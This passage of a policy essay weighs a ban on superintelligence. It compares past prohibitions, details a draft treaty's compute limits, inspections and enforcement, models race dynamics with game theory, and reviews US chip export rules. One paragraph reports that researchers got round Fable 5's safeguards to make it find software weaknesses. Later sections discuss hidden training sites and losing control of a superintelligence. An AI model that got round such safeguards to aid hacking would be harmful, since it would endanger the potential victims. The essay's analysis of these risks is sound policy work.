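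This is the best evidence on what happens when a government removes a leading model, but the measure is crude. Almost 93% of the programmers' changes were already being accepted before the release, which left little room for improvement, and in a sample of changes, 95% were approved by the same person who wrote them. Fable might have saved people hours or produced better code without affecting the acceptance rate. The study also covers only public software projects, so it can't show whether a scientist or a hospital lost anything important.

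The order may have prevented as little harm as it caused. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards that got it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several older models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it is right, hackers could have used the same substitute that let programmers keep working. The company did train a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless work.

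### Comparing the cases

Four features explain much of the difference between these bans: how good the substitute was, how much people wanted the banned thing, how easily others could notice a violation, and whether the thing harmed its users or someone else.

| Ban | Substitute | Demand | Seeing a breach | Who the banned thing harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Bootleg drink, sometimes poisonous | Strong | Hard | Drinkers, their families and babies |
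| Nuclear power, Germany | Coal and imports, which polluted more | Strong for electricity, weaker for reactors | Very easy | Mostly neighbours, if there was an accident |
| Nuclear power, Japan | Imported fuel, which cost more | The same | Very easy | The same |
| Short-handled hoe | Long hoe, nearly as good for growers | Weak | Easy in an open field, but inspectors were few | Workers, who did not choose it |
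| Biological weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Weak in most countries | Hard | Other people |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Other coding tools, or a way round the block | Moderate | Easy for the company, hard for users | People whose data OpenAI had collected |
| Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Strong for AI, weaker for this model | Fairly easy, because one company controlled access | Possible victims of hacking |
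| Superintelligence | Permitted AI and ordinary research | Very strong | Easy for huge data centres, hard for new algorithms | Potentially everyone |

For people who lose the banned thing, the substitute seems to matter most. Long hoes spared workers' backs at little cost, while coal smoke and poisoned gin created new victims. The substitute for superintelligence would vary with the task. It is already good for reading mammograms, but nobody knows how good it would be for discoveries as fundamental as CRISPR. In its first weeks, a pause that froze general models would resemble the suspension of Fable 5, when users could fall back on a model almost as good. After ten years, the permitted models might be far behind what developers could otherwise have built, so Hua's result is weak evidence about a long ban.

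A substitute can also bring back the danger. Growers who could not issue short hoes ordered workers to weed by hand. Similarly, developers barred from building a system might combine several permitted ones into something just as powerful. A law that bans a tool is easier to evade than one that bans the harm, although the harm is often more difficult to define.

A superintelligence ban resembles Prohibition more than the hoe ban because demand for the banned technology is strong. METR (2026) reports that a growing number of programmers refuse to join its experiments because they would have to do some tasks without AI. That shows how much they like today's tools, even though an earlier METR study found that AI slowed experienced programmers by about 20%. Demand for something stronger comes mainly from companies and governments. They are easier to watch than American drinkers were because there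 are far fewer of them, but they have more money and better lawyers.

Large data centres are about as hard to hide as reactors, but a small team improving an algorithm is about as easy to hide as a germ laboratory. Which matters more depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that tens of thousands of people can keep a secret for years when a state punishes anyone who talks.

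When an activity harms bystanders, the moral case for banning it is stronger, but the people doing it have less personal reason to obey. A drinker may stop because he fears for his liver, but a grower did not feel his workers' back pain. Superintelligence is unusual because an accident could kill its builders too. If they believe this, they should be careful, though each may still expect a rival to go ahead.

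No single case closely matches a ban on advanced AI. Nuclear power is the nearest in one way, since a government gave up steady benefits to avoid a rare disaster, but reactors have a long safety record and an accident can't end humanity. The weapons treaty also involved a fear of secret rivals, but germ weapons offered no prospect of curing cancer or creating wealth. The hoe ban shows that an industry's predictions of ruin can be worthless, but that doesn't mean patients' hopes for medical AI are worthless too.

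These seven cases could not settle the matter together either. Even if each of the four features were simply good or bad, there would be 16 combinations, more than twice the number of cases. The cases are also famous, and people mainly remember bans that fail badly, succeed against loud opposition or give economists a convenient experiment. A different selection would leave a different impression. The bans on child chimney sweeps and child camel jockeys eventually spared many children. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, after manufacturers found workable substitutes, and the layer is slowly recovering. Bans on leaded petrol protected children's brains almost everywhere. Someone who began with these cases might think that prohibitions nearly always reduce suffering, the opposite of what they might conclude from German coal smoke.

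Even with a large and fair sample of bans, researchers could count babies, back injuries and lines of code, but not catastrophes that a ban prevented. None of these bans was meant to stop a machine from taking control of the world.

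## What enforcing a ban would cost

A government that stopped developing superintelligence would want proof that its rivals had stopped too. The most detailed plan for getting it is a draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, wrote it to show how countries could carry out the kind of prohibition the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. They think the halt might have to last decades, and admit that governments do not yet have the will to agree to it.

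### Limits on training, chips and research

The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto, and a technical body would manage the details. Members would enforce the rules at home with their own penalties, such as the prison terms in the Sanders-Casar bill.

Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders-Casar pause. Training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations. The MIRI researchers would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

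Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a declared building. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. In data centres, they would use cameras, measure power and rerun some declared jobs to check whether the owner was training a new model or only running an old one.

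These limits would gradually fail if research continued, because each year better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third. The draft would therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general models and on more efficient chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosis and drug discovery, would stay legal. Officials would interview AI researchers and track where they worked.

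A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The plan therefore also relies on spy agencies and on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. If sanctions failed, members could sabotage or bomb an illegal data centre as a last resort.

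### Which machine help would survive

Developers rarely publish how much computing they used to train their newest models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times the draft's limit. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. The leading models of 2026 are therefore almost certainly far over the limit.

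| Training run | Operations | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers to a new language, using a billion word fragments | About 4 × 10^20 | Free |
| Most large downloadable models in a 2024 count by Epoch AI | 10^23 to 10^24 | Legal with permission |
| ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins | Just over 10^24 | Forbidden without an exemption |
| DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese general model from early 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
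| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Forbidden |

The table applies to new training, so programmers could keep using the chatbots they have, and Kenyan clinics could keep an assistant that runs on GPT-4o. Most programs that read X-rays would stay legal, as under the Sanders-Casar pause, but some narrow scientific systems, such as ESM3, already exceed the limit. The technical body could exempt medical systems and driverless cars, but the United States or China could veto any exemption.

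The MIRI researchers wrote these generous terms for the models of mid-2025, which they thought probably couldn't speed up AI research substantially. They warn that once models can, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how companies train them, which would be more invasive. METR's November estimate suggests that AI now speeds up AI research considerably. A treaty signed today would therefore probably have to restrict or closely supervise the best existing models, making it more burdensome than the original draft.

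### The costs its supporters accept

The researchers concede that the agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI and the American lead in AI. They also expect losses for industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and some risk that governments would abuse their new powers. They accept these harms because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable and think that continuing the race would be more dangerous. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, or doubts that a treaty would reduce it much, could reasonably reject the agreement.

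Inspection itself would be cheap. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and has a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. An AI inspectorate could spend ten times as much and still cost less than some individual data centres.

War could do far more harm. The draft would allow attacks on countries that never signed, some of which might have nuclear weapons. Suppose enforcing the ban carried a 10% chance of a war that killed 100 million people, each losing 30 healthy years. The expected loss would be 0.3 billion healthy years, more than the 0.2 billion assumed for all enforcement in the invented example. These inputs are guesses, but anyone who supports military enforcement should include an estimate of this loss in E.

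### Secret projects and countries that refuse to sign

Large data centres are hard to hide because 100,000 H100s use as much electricity as a town, but smaller ones are easier to hide. The first three columns below use the MIRI researchers' figures. The last two combine these figures with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and the final column also assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year.

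| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them | Time to break the 10^24 limit | Time to match Grok 4 | Time to match it after five years of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 2 months | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | Good | 28 hours | 1.6 years | 2.4 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 16 years | 24 days |
| 100 | Poor | 4 months | 160 years | 8 months |

A country with 1,000 hidden chips could break the treaty within a fortnight but would gain little at first. After five years of secret research, it could use them to match Grok 4 in less than a month. The agreement therefore depends heavily on its research ban, which is also the hardest part to verify because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new algorithm. The researchers argue that spy agencies could watch many of the relevant people, since the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.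 This is somewhat reassuring, but the Soviet Union hid far more weapons scientists. The researchers also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

A country that refused to sign might hope to overtake those that did, so the draft would deny it chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Denying chips would seriously hinder most countries but would not work against China or the United States, so the researchers want both as founders. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

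### Surveillance and concentrated power

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a ban need not intrude on ordinary people any more than nuclear controls do if governments act soon. It warns that after another ten years of research, people might be able to develop advanced AI on a laptop, which would be much harder to police.

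This is a good reply for people who only use AI, since hardly any of them own 16 H100s. It is less reassuring for AI researchers, who would face interviews and checks on their employment because of what they know. American courts have also never settled whether such a ban on publishing is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide the question.

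The agreement would also give Washington and Beijing unusual power over everyone else. They could amend it without the consent of other members, and might be able to switch off chips remotely. The MIRI researchers answer that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would command it. This comparison matters only if a superintelligence can be controlled, which they doubt. If they are right, the main reason for a ban is survival, and its powers over chips and researchers are a real drawback that preventing dictatorship does little to offset.

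### If the ban collapsed

The draft would let members keep their data centres so that people could go on using existing models. The researchers acknowledge that this would shorten the time a country would need to restart the race. If governments destroyed the chips and factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. With 100,000 H100s still in place, a country could repeat Grok 4's training in two months. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the later an agreement comes, the faster a country could break out of it.

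As safeguards, the draft would let the United States and China cap chip production, and would require a country that wanted to leave to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. A government leaving to race would probably ignore that duty. The research ban offers better protection, because algorithms would have improved less during the halt. A pause that restricted only computing power would risk a much bigger jump in AI capabilities afterward.

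### When self-interested countries would stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to argue that countries would not inevitably cheat on a moratorium. Critics often say that every country would, because the first to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. Two of the paper's seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

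In their model, two countries each decide whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both countries suffer a cost of C. A country that pauses can still win, but never loses control. When its rival pauses, a country does best to pause too if

C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r ÷ σ)) × q − 1

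Here r is the chance that a country loses control after winning by racing, q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Countries stop when their fear of losing control outweighs what they could gain by cheating.

In this example, two equal rivals compete in a contest where the winner takes everything, so W is 1 and q is 0.5. The value of r is 15%, the researchers' figure, and σ is 0.1.

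- If both countries pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5.
- If one cheats, its chance of winning rises to 82%. It wins safely 70% of the time and causes a catastrophe 12% of the time, so cheating is worth 0.70 − 0.12 × C.
- Cheating therefore stops paying once C is greater than about 1.6.

If its rival is already racing, a country does better to pause only when C exceeds about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each country will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it doesn't. Inspections could make a great difference in that range, but would make little difference below 1.6, because there both countries would rather cheat.

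A race between unequal rivals is harder to stop than one between equals. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, it will readily pause, but the country behind will cheat unless C is above about 3.7. The threshold depends even more on how risky governments believe racing is. If they thought it carried a 1% risk instead of 15% for the same gain in speed, the threshold for equal rivals would rise from 1.6 to about 38.

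In the model, racing is not always rational, which is enough to refute the critics' strongest claim. That does not mean governments are close to stopping. Roussel and colleagues cite the American and British safety measures of 2023 as signs that governments increasingly fear losing control, but President Trump revoked the main American measure in January 2025. His remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" suggests that he puts W near 1. The researchers also expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain. The model describes a temporary moratorium better than a permanent ban, because when both countries pause, somebody still eventually wins safely.

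### Moonshot and the American chip rule

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides Chinese companies with significant computing power. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule aims to stop customers from avoiding existing controls by renting chips in third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The draft treaty would require countries to declare clusters about a fiftieth of that size.

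Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its rival Z.AI has already missed a planned November release, and the new rule could delay that model until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes similar pressure across the industry.

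This is fair evidence that developers need computing power, but Moonshot's figure is a forecast made within days of the rule, not a measured effect. A longer gap between releases could also mean bigger improvements in each one. Z.AI's delay began before the rule and came partly from American companies' defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. American policy has also been inconsistent. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H100.

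Earlier controls left China with far less computing power, but its models are not far behind. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The best downloadable model, from Z.AI, was only six or seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October. Distillation probably explains some of this, so a worldwide limit might slow progress more than the American rule does, because nobody would be training stronger models for others to copy. Slowing developers is still much easier than stopping them, and only a near-complete stop would achieve what the MIRI researchers want.

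### Who would pay

Investors in AI and chip companies would lose the most money, and they can best afford it. Many of the companies' employees would have to change careers. Patients waiting for treatments that only banned systems could find would lose far more than either group, but their loss is part of R, the relief forgone, and should not count again as a cost of enforcement.

Enforcement would burden third countries as well. To stop chips from reaching China, the November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for qualifying customers with headquarters in the United States. A Brazilian hospital group that wants its own servers may therefore face a delay that an American competitor in the same city avoids.

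Poorer countries that rely on foreign models would at first lose little under the draft treaty. A university in Nairobi could adapt an existing model to Swahili without needing permission, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, runs on a single H100 GPU. Clinics that depend on a model they can't download would be less secure, because its owner could withdraw it at any time and might have no newer model to replace it.

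The larger loss would come later, as restrictions on better algorithms and chips slowed the fall in the price of AI. A price that hardly matters to a hospital in Boston can put a tool out of reach in rural Kenya. A country that refused to sign would lose access to new AI chips. One that signed could keep them under supervision, but it would have no vote on the limits unless the United States and China offered it a seat. Its people would share the protection from catastrophe, just as they now share a danger they never agreed to. Richer members could make the exchange fairer by paying for computing power and medical models in poorer ones. The draft suggests that countries pool resources but does not oblige any of them to contribute.
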